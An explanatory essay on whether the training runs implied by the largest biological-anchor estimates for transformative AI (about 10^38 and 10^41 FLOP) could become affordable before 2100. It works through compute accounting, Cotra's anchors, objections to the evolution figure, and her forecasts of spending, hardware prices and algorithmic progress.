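# Will the largest estimated training runs for transformative AI become affordable?

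## How the cost of a training run is reckoned

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody has built it. One way to forecast when somebody might is to estimate how much computation it would take and when a developer could pay for that much. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which derives six estimates from quantities in biology, such as the computing rate of the human brain. The lowest is not far above the largest computations that AI companies have already carried out. The two highest, which start from tasks that take years to learn and from the evolution of animal brains, are about two hundred billion and two hundred trillion times larger than those computations. Computers get cheaper, budgets grow and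 researchers find ways to train systems with less computation, so a run that looks unaffordable now may become affordable. How far those changes can go this century is disputed.

### What a training run is, and how to count it

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay summary of Cotra's method, gives the example of a network learning to tell dogs from cats. The network guesses at each of a million labelled photographs, and after each guess the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the network will do better on similar pictures. A language model learns in much the same way from text, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes how a developer builds a large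 computer, trains a model on a huge body of unstructured data, and then brings out particular abilities with further methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The training run is the continuous computation that produces the model. Experiments before the run and use of the model afterwards are separate expenses.

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in it. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a measure of a machine's speed.

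The total number of operations can be calculated from either the model or the hardware. In a simple network, Cotra notes, each parameter accounts for roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. By the usual rule of thumb, working out the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six per parameter per token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training run took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The hardware calculation multiplies the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second will perform 5 × 10^26 in 10^7 seconds (a little under four months).

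Many developers disclose too little for either calculation. In those cases Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of training runs, infers the compute from benchmark scores, by looking at how much compute other models of known size needed to score equally well. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. An error of that size hardly matters against a gap of eleven or fourteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though it matters more when estimating a growth rate from two or three recent models.

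### Why forecasters use compute as a yardstick

In a 2022 guide to Cotra's method, Epoch AI gave several reasons for treating compute as the main constraint. Many of the techniques behind the success of neural networks were decades old, and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute to run them. Bigger runs also improve models by fairly regular amounts, and FLOP are easy to count, whereas "data" and "algorithms" have no standard unit. The guide added that training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance only 44-fold since 2012.

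That last comparison is out of date. The 44-fold figure came from image recognition and stopped at 2018. For language models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate, based on 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. Compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so the two rates are closer than the earlier comparison suggests.

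Raw size can also be a misleading guide to what a model can do. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, and some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements the other companies had made. OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity instead, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed the idea in a personal capacity, saying that much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently, which a count of raw compute misses. These points seem right, but perplexity has no price, so a question about affordability has to start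 from compute, which does, and then correct for efficiency.

### Dollars, prices and algorithms

The correction is one of three factors in a simple identity:

affordable effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency

The first factor is limited by willingness to spend, the most that any one project would pay for a single run. The second, FLOP per dollar, is the price-performance of the hardware. Multiplying these two factors gives raw compute, the number of operations the hardware will actually perform. The third factor converts raw compute into effective compute, the number of operations that the algorithms of a chosen base year would have needed to get the same result.

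In 2020, the base year, a project with a billion dollars could buy about 10^26 FLOP at the price Cotra used, about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she called optimistic for that year. Its effective compute is also 10^26 FLOP, because no time has passed for algorithms to improve. Suppose that some years later the budget is ten times as large, a dollar buys ten times as many FLOP, and algorithms need a tenth of the compute. The project can then perform 10^28 operations, enough to train a model that would have required 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods.

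One can instead account for better algorithms by leaving the supply in raw FLOP and dividing the requirement by ten. Either method works, but using both counts the better algorithms twice. This mistake is easy to make when comparing a recent training run with Cotra's estimates, because they all assume the algorithms of 2020.

The conversion is also less certain than the other two factors. Halving every 8.4 months for five years gives a gain of about 140-fold, so a raw run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would equal some 7 × 10^28 in 2020 terms. But the 95% confidence interval on the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts the five-year gain anywhere from about 10,000-fold to 18-fold. The gain on whatever task would make an AI transformative may also differ from the gain on predicting text.

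The three factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that together they increase effective compute about tenfold a year, and describes this figure as conservative.

### The price of a run and the price of a data center

A training run uses a data center for a few months, and the hardware stays in use afterwards. Cost estimates therefore charge the run only for the share of the hardware's life that it uses, plus energy. On this basis, Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch's database, puts the cost of the most expensive runs so far at hundreds of millions of dollars. Building a whole site costs far more. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion. If that equipment lasted five years and one run used all of it for three months, the run's share would be a twentieth of the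 cost, or $1.75 billion before electricity.

A training run can look cheap compared with the data center it runs on, but someone has to pay for the whole site before the run begins. They will do so only if there is other work to fill the site's remaining years of use.

Company accounts combine the cost of training with the cost of research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Research is a substantial part of such totals because developers run many trial experiments before they commit to an expensive run. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as explaining that a developer wants to be sure of the algorithm first, so that the big outlay "actually pay[s] off". The identity above leaves out those experiments, so it understates the cost of a new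 model by the amount spent on them.

### The size of training runs in late 2026

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold), or about 10,000-fold in total. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives fivefold, but it takes its chart of training compute from Epoch, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

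The largest published compute estimate has nevertheless barely risen since early 2025. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP, and its figure of 4.6 × 10^26 is almost the same as Grok 4's. Fivefold growth a year from there would have brought the largest estimate to nearly 8 × 10^27 by November 2026. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have trained much larger models whose size outsiders don't know, because the closed models of 2026 have no published compute estimates. OpenAI reports a steep improvement in its models during 2026 and attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, but gives no FLOP figure.

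The hardware for a bigger run exists. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, is equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, the whole site could perform 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP in under four months, which is close to the trend. It is unknown whether xAI or anyone else has used an entire site of that size for one run, so the 5 × 10^26 figure is best read as a lower bound.

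In the long run, the sources of growth in compute matter more than the exact size of the record run. Epoch estimates that the cost of frontier runs rises 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises by 49%. Together these imply 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, very near the measured rate. (The periods differ, 2020 onwards for compute and 2023 onwards for chip prices, so some of the fit may be luck.) About three quarters of the growth, in orders of magnitude, therefore comes from spending more money. At fivefold growth a year, raw compute would go from 5 × 10^26 to 10^38 FLOP in about sixteen years. If spending still rose 3.5-fold a year, the final run would cost more than 10^17 dollars, roughly a thousand times what the world produces annually. The present trend therefore can't continue as far as the high estimates. If runs that large ever become affordable, slower-growing factors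 such as chip performance per dollar will have to contribute far more of the growth.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra calls each of her estimates an anchor. She gives each anchor a probability distribution, many orders of magnitude wide, over the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She also weights each anchor by how likely she thinks it is to be the right one. Three of the anchors assume a network that runs on about ten times the computation of the human brain. They differ in the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model must process before it is clear whether a change to the model helped.

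| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computing from birth to age 32, scaled up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-level computing, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
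| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. The lifetime median was 10^27 until Cotra lowered the probability of training run sizes that companies could already afford, arguing that if such small runs were enough, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already.

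These medians are from her text. Epoch's 2022 guide gives 10^32 for the short horizon, 10^33 for the genome and 10^37 for the long horizon, which differ from her figures by up to a factor of ten. It gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon a weight of 20%.

Her weights give a 65% chance that the medium-horizon anchor or a cheaper one is the right guide, so she does not expect to need as much compute as the long-horizon and evolution anchors imply. They matter as an outer limit, because if even runs that large became affordable, a shortage of compute would be a poor reason to think transformative AI must stay out of reach. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the long-horizon median would cost 10^21 dollars and the evolution median 10^24. Karnofsky quotes a lower price, a million trillion dollars (10^18), for a model whose every attempt at a task takes days, weeks or months. At the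 same rate, that would buy 10^35 FLOP, which is between the medium and long medians. That much money does not exist, and he remarks that it is no surprise nobody has tried.

The forecast depends on when this changes or, as Karnofsky puts it, when training will be "cheap enough that we can expect someone to do it". A run is affordable in this sense once at least one project, whether a company or a government, could raise the money and would choose to spend it on that run, even if doing so would be reckless.

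## How the largest compute estimates are derived

Cotra derived the two largest estimates in different ways. For the long-horizon anchor (about 10^38 FLOP), she estimated how much computation it would take to train an ordinary neural network on the scale of a human brain if each training example covered about a year of experience. For the evolution anchor (about 10^41 FLOP), she left the design of the model open and estimated the total computation done by animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Both figures are amounts of raw computation and assume the algorithms of 2020.

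### The training formula

The long-horizon figure comes from one formula:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person gets through in one second, which is about three tokens when reading. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that convert P into the number of samples the model must learn from, where one sample is H subjective seconds of experience. The formula multiplies the operations per subjective second by the subjective seconds per sample and by the number of samples.

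Cotra puts F at about 10^16. She estimates that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and she multiplies this by ten because she thinks the network designs of 2020 are somewhat cruder than the brain's.

She derives the parameter count from F. In most networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 operations each time data passes through the network, and she expects a model working at human speed to need between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second. Together, these ranges allow 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She settles on about 3 × 10^14, a little below the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in a human brain and well over a thousand times the size of GPT-3.

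She based K and α on how the data needs of existing models grow with their size. In a worked example, she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With this α, a model ten times as large needs about six times as many samples. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would then need 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 samples, or about 6.5 × 10^14, which is roughly two per parameter.

The remaining factor, H, is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. If one second is enough, the total is 10^16 × 1 × 6.5 × 10^14 = 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. A one-year horizon is about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, which raises the total for the same network to about 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

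| Effective horizon length | Result of multiplying the central inputs (FLOP) | Cotra's reported median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7 × 10^30 | none given |
| 32 seconds (middle of the short range) | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| 8.8 hours (middle of the medium range) | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| 1 year (middle of the long range) | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

The last two columns differ because Cotra gave every input a wide probability distribution, simulated the result and reported the median, which need not equal the product of the central values. They differ by a factor of twenty for the short horizon but only two for the long one.

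Her long-horizon range runs from about twelve days to 32 years. (Her text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end, but that doesn't fit the one-year median she reports.) Even within this one anchor, the choice of horizon changes the compute estimate by three orders of magnitude.

### Why a lesson might last a year

Cotra argues that a model that could transform the economy would have to learn unfamiliar work about as efficiently as a person does. The procedure that trains today's networks is far less efficient. She estimates that GPT-3 read for about 3,000 subjective years in training, and that AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft, practised for 400,000. She doubts that researchers could, within a few years, write a learning procedure that matches people's efficiency. She thinks they would more likely use the inefficient procedure to search for a model that itself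 learns more efficiently, an approach called meta-learning.

To find out which of two nearly identical models of this kind learns new skills faster, a developer has to let both learn something substantial, which takes time. In natural selection, the equivalent comparison happened about once a generation, and an animal generation probably lasted several months or years over most of the relevant history. She uses that generation length as her starting guess for H. At one year per sample, 6.5 × 10^14 samples amount to 650 trillion years of experience.

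She also applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She assumed a one-hour horizon, 10^11 operations per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters, which puts the model between a bee and a mouse in scale. The result is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and she thought this price explained why nobody had built such a model by 2020. But its absence is equally consistent with meta-learning not working.

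A real training run would mix tasks of different lengths, and H would then be an average. If 99% of the samples last a second and 1% last a year, the average is still more than three days and the total is about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, nearly all of it used for the year-long samples. Cotra also considered a rule under which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to tasks of the next length, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. Nobody knows the right share, and these two averages differ by five orders of magnitude.

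It is also uncertain whether one average horizon can capture the requirement. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests splitting training into phases, each with its own horizon, and estimating the compute for each phase separately, though its author had not yet tested this.

A long horizon leads to an estimate of 10^38 only if the model also has a brain-sized parameter count. For the genome anchor, Cotra assumes even longer horizons, of one to 32 years, but gets only 3 × 10^33 because the model has 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. She doubts that researchers could design such a compact model soon. She finds it more plausible that the genome's size reflects how little has to be learned over long periods, and that the rest can be learned from short tasks.

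She calls the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side, because it assumes no shortcut would let a model learn long tasks from short ones. The estimate could still be too low if the training procedure got stuck no matter how long it ran, or if a transformative model had to be far larger than a brain. She gives an 80% chance that this anchor or one requiring less compute would work with 2020 algorithms, but can see how someone would put the chance at a third.

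### Adding up evolution

Natural selection did produce human intelligence, so the computing that went into it may indicate how much is enough. Cotra's evolution anchor supposes that developers have hardly any better way of finding an efficient learner than to rerun natural selection, starting from a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. The sum itself is short:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second each = 10^25 FLOP per second

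10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The length of time is the most certain input. Animals split off from other complex life about 600 million years ago, or about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. The other two inputs are the number of nematodes, a group of tiny worms, and the computation each one performs. Estimates of their number range from 10^20 to 10^22. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, which she treats as equivalent to about 10,000 operations a second.

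Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode because tiny animals have probably been about as numerous all along. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the nematodes, but there have been billions of people only very recently. "Ancestor" is a loose word here, because the sum covers whole populations and most of those animals have no human descendants. Cotra says she spent the least time on this anchor.

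In an older count, Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) multiplied 10^19 insects by the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, then by ten to account for other animals, to get 10^25 neurons alive at a time. The compute required depends on how faithfully each neuron is simulated. The paper estimated that the simplest models of single neurons need about 1,000 operations a second and that an electrically realistic one needs 1.2 million. More detail would add three or four orders of magnitude, and modelling whole groups of neurons together might reduce the total by two or three.

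For a one-year run that covers a billion years of evolution, they give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. The low end appears to be an error, because even one operation per neuron per second, the lowest rate their inputs allow, comes to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. Cotra's figure is therefore near the bottom of what their method supports. If intelligence depends on the electrical details of neurons, the estimate would be closer to 4 × 10^47 FLOP.

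### A check from energy

Computing takes energy, and the Earth receives a known amount of it. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) uses that amount to look for a ceiling on the evolution figure. It starts from a calculation by Ege Erdil, who took the Earth's energy budget to be 4 × 10^24 joules a year and applied Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Real systems use far more energy than that minimum, and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. After making rough allowances for both, Erdil arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

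Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical limit with human efficiency. One version divides the brain's computing rate by the energy in a person's food, and the other divides it by the energy the brain alone uses. They then assume that all the energy that reached the Earth became computation at that efficiency. Since much of that energy bounces back into space or warms the air, they regard the result as a generous upper limit. It comes to 2 × 10^40 FLOP with the food conversion and 6 × 10^40 with the brain conversion. Food only sets the conversion rate, and it gives the lower figure because most of what a person eats fuels the rest of the body. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses are far lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

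Both ceilings are within a factor of about six of Cotra's 10^41, but it is hard to put much trust in the agreement because the inputs given in the text imply a far higher total. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on about 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, 4 × 10^24 joules a year for a billion years would yield about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, more than a million times the stated ceiling. The totals come from a separate spreadsheet, which must use much smaller inputs than the text does.

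Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft after spending about ten hours a week on it for two months. They say the conversion from energy to FLOP is unintuitive and "might be fundamentally flawed". Many of their inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Estimates of the brain's computing rate, on which both conversions depend, run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Cotra's long-horizon figure also depends on this rate, because she derives the parameter count from it. A rate ten times as high would raise her compute requirement about sixtyfold.

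If their ceilings are right, they lower the evolution figure by less than a factor of ten, which would make little difference to whether anyone could afford the training run. Two other objections could change the figure much more.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra's sum covers only brains. Natural selection also required a world with food, weather, predators and bodies, which a developer would have to simulate too. Ahuja and Schmidt took up the subject because of this objection, which they credit to the forecaster Nuño Sempere, but gave up after about twenty hours because they couldn't find a principled way to decide how detailed the simulated world must be.

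The estimates Ahuja and Schmidt collected for simulating an environment vary enormously. Sempere mentions the computer game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. Running it for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a supercomputer simulation of the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29. Both are trivial additions to 10^41. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom, at one operation per atom per second. The blog post gives a total of 10^70, but its inputs multiply to 10^60, and Ahuja and Schmidt think the larger number is probably a typo. They also think one operation is far too few for a real molecular simulation, and they call the allowance for non-human life and the environment arbitrary.

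As a middle case, suppose that simulating the environment takes as much compute as simulating the brains, 10^25 FLOP per second, which doubles the total. This is about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second for each 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, roughly the output of one graphics processor and enough for quite a detailed landscape. But it is only 10,000 FLOP per second for each of 10^21 worms, no more than a worm's own nervous system uses. If every worm needed surroundings as rich as a game of Minecraft, the total would be about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. So the objection has force mainly if the detail must be simulated separately for each animal, rather than once for each patch of ground.

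Cotra expects simulating environments to take much less compute than running the models that act in them. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that a copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. A purpose-built environment could directly reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving rather than fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. It could also test a creature's abilities in far fewer operations than simulating its whole life would take.

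The evolution figure is persuasive because the process behind it is known to have worked once. A developer who substitutes a smaller population and an invented world is no longer repeating that process, and, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, the estimate then rests on guesses about what might work. Environments that take little compute to simulate may well be enough, but evolution's success doesn't show that they are.

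### Whether evolution got lucky

Evolution's success on Earth may also be a poor guide to how much computing evolving intelligence usually takes. Shulman and Bostrom contrast the possibility that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with the possibility that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, observers would find that it had evolved on their own planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have no observers. If the second possibility is true, rerunning Earth's history once would almost certainly fail to produce human-level intelligence, and 10^41 FLOP would be far too low an estimate.

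Philosophers disagree about how to reason about such a selection effect. Under one principle, the self-indication assumption, a person should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. Vastly more such observers exist if they evolve easily, so the worry almost disappears. But under the same principle, anyone who gives some initial probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like them must become certain of it, which many people take as a reason to reject the principle. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers of their kind. The fact that humans evolved is then no evidence about how hard it was for them to evolve, so that has to be judged from other evidence.

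Some of that evidence comes from other intelligent animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses developed memory and tool use on their own branch, as did crows and elephants on theirs. The selection effect guarantees that people will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not anywhere else. Its presence in other lineages is therefore evidence that getting from the first nervous systems to fairly complex brains was not extremely difficult. It is weaker evidence about the final step to human ability, which no other lineage has taken, or about the nervous system itself, which evolved only once.

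The timing of human evolution also gives evidence of how many unlikely steps it took. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, where outsiders hear only of the successes. In those successes, even a lock that takes a million years on average will have been opened in a fraction of an hour, and the time left over at the end will be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. The Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which suggests that evolution passed few very unlikely steps, probably fewer than eight. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them came after the split from chimpanzees. However, a compute estimate depends on how hard each step was, which the timing does not limit.

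Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil estimated the correction using a model of Hanson's in which about one planet in 10^20 gives rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. The chance of completing several hard steps rises steeply with the time available, so lengthening one run takes far less computation than repeating it 10^20 times. With six hard steps, Hanson's middle estimate, the chance rises with roughly the sixth power of the time, so a run about 2,000 times as long would be enough. With three steps, it would have to be about five million times as long. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably within six orders of magnitude, which would put the evolution figure at up to 10^47. He also argued that no correction may be needed if the abilities that matter all appeared in the last ten million years, too short a span for a hard step to be likely.

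### Whether "upper bound" is the right name

Cotra accounts for these doubts in her weights rather than by adjusting the evolution figure. She puts 10% on the evolution anchor and 10% on the possibility that every anchor is too low, in which case her forecast assumes no transformative AI this century. She could imagine someone defending 25% for that possibility, but not 50%.

Her main reason is that natural selection searched for intelligence inefficiently. The size of a population depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, and whether an animal survives is partly luck. If evolution used 10^25 FLOP per second, the largest training run with a published compute estimate equals about fifty seconds of evolution, yet today's models can do far more than the first animals could. (This comparison favors the models, because they learn from text written by humans, who are themselves products of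 evolution.) Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could save many orders of magnitude of compute, but say the number of orders might as easily be 5 as 10 or 25. Cotra still kept the estimate at 10^41 FLOP. She calls this an "easy fudge" to make up for computation she had left out, such as that done by organisms before neurons evolved.

If one accepts Cotra's way of converting synapses into FLOP, 10^41 is probably within a few orders of magnitude of the number of operations in animal nervous systems. It is a much less certain estimate of what a developer would need, and could be millions of times too low, or too high by an even larger factor. The long-horizon figure is no more certain, because Cotra extends a trend in data needs to a network over a thousand times larger than any comparable language model she could observe, then multiplies the result by a horizon length taken from an analogy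 with animal generations.

Ahuja and Schmidt call the evolution anchor a "soft upper bound", but 10^38 and 10^41 are better described as high estimates. Both are medians, so Cotra gives roughly even odds that the requirement exceeds each figure if the anchor behind it is the right one. On her weights, a developer who could perform 10^41 operations with 2020 algorithms would have at most about an 85% chance of having enough compute. That is 80% from the anchors with lower compute requirements plus 5% from half of the evolution anchor's 10%.

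## The case that even the largest runs become affordable this century

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks developers will probably be able to afford even the long-horizon and evolution runs before 2100. Cotra's model supports the same conclusion, though she is more cautious about it. She forecasts how fast budgets will grow, chip prices will fall and algorithms will improve. Karnofsky adds an argument about what would happen once compute was that plentiful.

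### Cotra's three curves

Cotra forecasts the three factors of affordable effective compute separately, from 2025 to 2100. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that she models each as a logistic curve, which grows at a steady exponential rate and then levels off at a ceiling, so her forecasts depend as much on the ceilings as on the growth rates.

Cotra assumes that spending on one training run will start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, with that GDP growing 3% a year. Hadshar collects Cotra's reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The big technology companies each held roughly $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times as large. Cotra thought such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project that might transform the economy, so by 2040 it could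 spend hundreds of billions of dollars. She estimated that the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final run, and settled on $100 billion for that compute. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years, spending must double about every two years.

Cotra's 1% ceiling comes from two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP in total, and the Apollo Program about 3.6% over its four peak years. But those figures are for whole projects, while Cotra's 1% covers only the compute for one run. If the whole project still cost two to ten times as much as that compute, as in her ratio, it would take 2% to 10% of a year's GDP, which could be well above Apollo's share.

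In her spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and that amount doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 10^24. Prices fell more slowly between 2008 and 2018, but she chose a faster rate because the older, quicker trend had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes in the type of hardware used.

She could also name improvements that would account for most of the first twenty years' progress. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors and 6 from chips designed for deep learning. It adds a factor of 2 each from spreading chip-design costs over longer product lives, spreading the purchase price over more years of use, and economies of scale. Together these multiply to 144, slightly short of the 256 that doubling every 2.5 years for twenty years would give. But that is just over two of the seven orders of magnitude between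 her 2020 price and the ceiling. The other five depend on technologies such as optical or reversible computing, and on improvements nobody has thought of yet.

Of all her numbers, Cotra considered the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". She had not interviewed any hardware experts or read the industry's own technical forecasts, and she trusted her forecast curve only until about 2040.

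The algorithmic curve differs by anchor:

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction | Median FLOP by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 10^36 |

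(The reductions are round numbers. The short-horizon medians differ by a factor of about 30, not 100.)

Her main evidence was that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can tune their methods directly to an image benchmark but don't yet have a transformative model to tune. She gave the largest reductions to the anchors with the highest requirements because they leave the most room for improvement. She spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast.

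### Which factor carries the result

The model's spending ceiling is 1% of US GDP, which Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts at $233 billion in 2021. With 3% annual growth, the ceiling becomes about $740 billion in 2060 and $2.4 trillion in 2100. Spending that doubles every two years from $1 billion reaches the ceiling in about 2042.

The table below applies each growth rate until the growing quantity reaches its ceiling, and counts algorithmic gains from 2025. Cotra's curves flatten more gradually, so her model would reach each level somewhat later.

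| | 2025 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on one run | $1 billion | $740 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^21 | 10^24 |
| Raw compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 | 2 × 10^36 |
| Effective compute with the long-horizon gain (10,000-fold at most) | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^40 |
| Effective compute with the evolution gain (100,000-fold at most) | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^41 |

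More money and better hardware alone are not enough to reach either of the two highest estimates by 2100. The raw compute available then is still about 40 times too small for the long-horizon median of 10^38 FLOP and about 40,000 times too small for the evolution median of 10^41 FLOP. With better algorithms, the long-horizon run becomes affordable in the early 2060s and the evolution run in the late 2070s.

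Cheaper hardware contributes the most growth between 2025 and 2100, at 6.4 orders of magnitude. Higher spending contributes 3.4 and better algorithms 4 or 5. The case that both runs become affordable fails without the algorithmic gains, which Cotra studied less than hardware or spending.

Algorithms would have to improve only about 40-fold, rather than 10,000-fold, for the long-horizon run to be affordable in 2100. The evolution result has almost no margin, since effective compute exceeds the median by only a factor of 2.4 even with the full 100,000-fold gain from algorithms.

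Whether the evolution run becomes affordable by 2100 depends on the exact hardware ceiling. *Transformative AI and Compute* and Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* both describe Cotra's ceiling as six orders of magnitude of progress. Counted from her 2020 price, that would be 10^23 FLOP per dollar, a tenth of the figure in her spreadsheet, and the run would still cost about four times too much in 2100. Since the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP is itself a median, her model gives at most slightly better than even odds of affording enough compute by 2100 if that anchor is right.

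The case is much stronger for the anchors that require less compute. Under Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices, developers could afford the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP in the mid-2060s even with no algorithmic progress. Her weights for that anchor and the smaller ones add up to 65%, or 60% with the figures in Epoch AI's summary. Someone who accepts those forecasts can therefore doubt all her assumptions about algorithms and still expect developers to be able to afford a run that is more likely than not large enough.

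### The probabilities Cotra drew from it

Combining the three curves with the weighted anchors gives the probability that a sufficient run is affordable by a given year. Epoch AI reports this probability as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. The probability is still well below 100% in 2100, partly because she reserved 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the upper halves of the long-horizon and evolution distributions.

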